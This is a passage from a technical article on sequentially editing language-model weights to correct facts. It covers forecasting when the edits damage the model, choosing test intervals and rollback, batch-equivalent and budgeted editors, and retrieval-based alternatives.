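The first assumption fits language models badly, because copies of a model start out identical. The randomness comes from the stream of edits, as an accumulated-shock model assumes. The first assumption makes more sense when a company applies the same corrections to many fine-tuned versions of one model, because those versions start in different states.

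The second assumption holds trivially if "state" means all the weights and "severity" means the exact edit. It assumes much more if a forecaster sorts edits into two or three kinds, because edits of the same kind can do different amounts of damage.

The third assumption conflicts with the simplest accumulated-shock model. In that model, the relative spread in lives is s/√(Lm), or 9.5% in the example. If hard edits do four times as much damage, with four times the standard deviation, the life falls to 250 edits and the relative spread doubles to 19%, because differences in damage average out less over fewer edits. A forecaster should therefore measure the variation in lives separately for each kind of edit, rather than copy it from the kind that is easiest to test.

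### When rehearsal is better than forecasting

A maintainer with the next 100 corrections in hand can write them into a copy of the model, test it, and delete the copy if it fails. This is likely to be more reliable than any damage model's forecast. Ren and colleagues measured about 14 seconds per AlphaEdit edit on Llama-3.1-8B, so 100 edits would take about 23 minutes, plus the time for the tests.

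Forecasting is still useful when the future edits are unknown. A maintainer may need to decide in January whether a model can take a year of corrections without failing or whether to budget for retraining. The maintainer can use pilot streams of edits in place of the real ones, but the result is a forecast, with all the uncertainty described above.

It is also useful when evaluation takes a lot of time or labour, such as days of agent work or expert review. Aircraft fleets pose a similar problem. In *Fleet Prognosis with Physics-informed Recurrent Neural Networks*, Nascimento and Viana (2019) simulated 300 aeroplanes that fly different mixtures of four missions. The forecaster knows the loads on every aeroplane but has crack measurements for only 60, taken at the end of the fifth year. A neural network learns how load and crack length determine the stress at the crack, and the Paris law is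 used to calculate crack growth from that stress. The hybrid model tracked crack growth accurately, even when the inspected aeroplanes were not representative of the fleet.

A company with 300 customised copies of a language model could try the same approach. It would have a complete record of the edits to each copy and could run the expensive tests on 60 of them. But the simulation was easier than the real task would be, because its data came from the same Paris law, with the same constants, that was built into the forecasting model. Nobody yet knows what law to build into a forecasting model for edits.

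### Inspections, margins and rollback

Nascimento and Viana distinguish condition-based maintenance, which responds to a machine's measured state, from predictive maintenance, which uses a forecast of its wear. A maintainer of an edited model needs both, because tests can miss a sudden collapse and forecasts can be wrong.

The interval between tests should depend on how quickly the pilot runs went from detectable damage to failure. For the model that starts at 0.6275 on MMLU and fails at 0.44, a fall to 0.58 on 1,000 questions is about three standard errors, which is enough to notice. If the fastest pilot run took 200 edits to get from 0.58 to 0.44, testing every 100 edits gives the maintainer two chances to catch the decline. If some pilot runs collapsed within a few edits, no practical interval gives a warning, and the maintainer has to rely on a limit on the number of edits. If the maintainer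 edits a copy and releases it only after it passes, a collapse wastes work but never reaches users.

The limit on edits should be low enough that failure before the next test is unlikely. Pilot runs can check this directly, but it takes many of them to show that the risk is very low. If 20 streams all reach the limit without failing, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 streams with no failures, which would require almost 1,200 hours of editing at 1,000 AlphaEdit edits per stream. Claims of very low risk therefore usually depend on the damage model's assumptions as well as on evidence.

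After a failed test, the maintainer should restore the last version that passed. Saving versions takes little space because an editing method changes only a few matrices. In Llama-3-8B, the five that MEMIT usually edits take up about 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The maintainer also needs a log of every edit and any statistics that the editing method keeps. Rollback removes only the damage done after the restored version was saved, so that version can't take as many further edits as an unedited model.

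The maintainer can rebuild the model by going back to the original weights and applying the corrections jointly, leaving out any that are outdated. If a company changed its chief executive three times, the sequential model received three edits, but the rebuilt one needs only the latest. A practical rule would be to rebuild whenever the damage sum reaches its limit, or sooner if a test fails.

### Batch-equivalent editing

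Batch-equivalent editing avoids the need for periodic rebuilding by keeping the model close to the joint solution after every edit. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues write Δ for the total change that past edits have made to the matrix. With the default weighting, the next edit gives

$$\Delta_{\text{next}} = \Delta + (r - \Delta k)\,(A^{-1}k)^{\top}$$

Here k is the new fact's key, and r is the gap between the wanted value and the original model's output for that key. A is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys of all the edits, including the new one, and over keys from ordinary text. Δk is the change that earlier edits already make to this fact's output. If Δk equals r, the update is zero.

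Two features prevent the runaway weight growth seen with other editors. The method subtracts what earlier edits have done, and it computes keys and gaps from a saved copy of the original weights, so the targets can't grow along with the edited matrix. As long as the sizes of the keys and gaps stay below fixed limits, the weight norm has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of edits.

The table shows results for a batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, with one CounterFact edit per step. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice.

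| Edits | Edit success | Success on paraphrases | Locality | MMLU | Sentiment test | Norm of layer 4 | Norm of layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% | 83.0% | 170 | 181 |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% | 84.0% | 193 | 185 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% | 81.5% | 212 | 189 |

General capability barely changed. The scores all end in .0 or .5, which suggests tests of about 200 questions, so a two-point fall in MMLU could easily be noise. The norms still grew, by 25% in layer 4 and 4% in layer 6, but growth in layer 4 slowed from 7 to 3 per 1,000 edits. Edit success fell so steadily that a straight line through the five scores from 1,000 to 5,000 edits predicts 91.6% at 10,000, almost exactly the recorded figure.

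Locality was low throughout, and it fell by more than a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. On ZsRE it fell less, from 38.2% to 37.2%.

Other editors did worse over the same number of edits. With a version of MEMIT that protects past edits but isn't batch-equivalent, the norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, at the same time as sentiment accuracy and edit success fell sharply. This timing suggests that the norm may not be useful as an early warning. Methods such as PRUNE and RECT, applied to a version of AlphaEdit that doesn't account for its earlier edits, postponed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

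The equivalence is exact only for edits to a single layer, or to several layers that the editor treats independently. MEMIT normally lets changes in earlier layers affect the targets for later ones, so its result can differ from the joint solution, although Liu and colleagues report that performance remains strong. Rounding errors also build up over a long run, but occasionally rebuilding from the original weights would remove them.

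The method should need a manageable amount of compute, because the editor can update the inverse of A after each edit without recomputing it. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) uses the same kind of update in its editor, RLSEdit, and estimates that a direct implementation of AlphaEdit needs on the order of d³ operations per edit for keys with d entries, plus d² for every earlier edit. Editing with AlphaEdit therefore gets slower as edits accumulate. For Llama-3-8B, d is 14,336, so d³ is about 3 trillion and d² is about 200 million.

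### A running budget for lost knowledge

Another approach is to control damage during editing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, measure the "preservation loss", the squared error in the edited matrix's outputs for a sample of keys that should not change. They set a budget D for its long-run average, as a multiple of the loss after one edit. Before each step, the editor adjusts how much weight it gives to preserving old knowledge relative to writing new facts. With their default settings, the rule simplifies to

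$$w_{t+1} = \max\left(1,\; w_t + \frac{P_t}{D} - 1\right)$$

where P is the preservation loss after step t and w is the weight on preservation. The weight starts at 1. If the loss runs 20% over budget for five steps, the weight doubles to 2, and it keeps rising until the loss comes back down. Underspending lowers the weight again, but never below 1, so the editor can't save up unused budget for later.

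The method kept the preservation loss within budget over 10,000 edits in batches of 100. On Llama-3-8B, edit success on CounterFact was 94.61%, compared with 72.60% for AlphaEdit. GLUE scores stayed good through 20,000 edits, while every other editor tested had scores near zero by 10,000. Adding the budget to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT also improved their results, but the paper gives two different figures for the average gain on general tasks, 32.63% and 41.11%.

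Staying within the budget did not prevent all damage. Specificity on Llama-3-8B fell from 89.73% to 69.01%, a loss of about half its lead over a ruined model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did little testing of mathematics and programming. A forecaster can't use preservation loss to measure damage under this budget, because the editor holds it steady whatever else happens. Wang and colleagues set D from the loss after a single edit, which measures how much one edit disturbs the model but not how much disturbance the model can take. It would be more informative to run pilots at several budgets and find the largest one at which the model still passes the capability tests.

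### Leaving the weights alone

A maintainer can avoid cumulative damage to the weights by storing corrections as text. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the relevant corrections and adds them to the prompt. Ren and colleagues tested one such method, SCR, which three of them had introduced earlier, against AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 ZsRE facts.

| | SCR | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
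| Correct answers on updated facts | 84.8% | 74.0% |
| Locality | 17.2% | 9.7% |
| Correct answers that require reasoning from an updated fact | 46.3% | 13% |
| Time to add a fact | Almost none | 14.07 seconds |
| Time to answer a question | 1.75 seconds | 0.83 seconds |

SCR does better on every measure of quality, but it takes about twice as long to answer each question. It saves time on each edit, but the extra 0.92 seconds per question cancels out that saving after about 15 questions. For 1,000 facts, that is around 15,000 questions, which a popular service might receive within minutes. Weight editing is therefore faster overall for a busy service, as long as the edits don't make the model fail.

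Retrieval also gets harder as the store grows. With three retrieved items per question, the share of correct answers fell from 95% with 100 stored facts to 86% with 1,000. With 1,000 facts, retrieving five items raised the share to 91%, but retrieving ten gave 88%. Memory use stayed at about 31 gigabytes in all of these tests. After the full sequence of updates, only 46% of SCR's answers to unrelated questions matched the original model's word for word, though many of the differences may be harmless rewording. AlphaEdit did far worse, at 1.3%. Removing a bad correction from the store takes effect immediately, unlike reversing an edit in the weights.

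Retrieval can't replace model editing for unlearning requests, because a retrieved instruction not to repeat someone's personal data leaves that data in the model's weights. The instruction may also have to include some of the data.

A maintainer who plans to switch from editing to retrieval should do so before the model fails. When Ren and colleagues added retrieval (SCR) to already edited models, the model edited with MEMIT answered 94% of questions about updated facts correctly after 100 edits and none after 500. In their separate test of MEMIT without retrieval, edit success was still 71% after 500 edits. Unless the two runs differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain, the edited model could still recite its new facts but could no longer use a longer prompt. Running a short test with supplied documents at every inspection would show whether retrieval is still an option.
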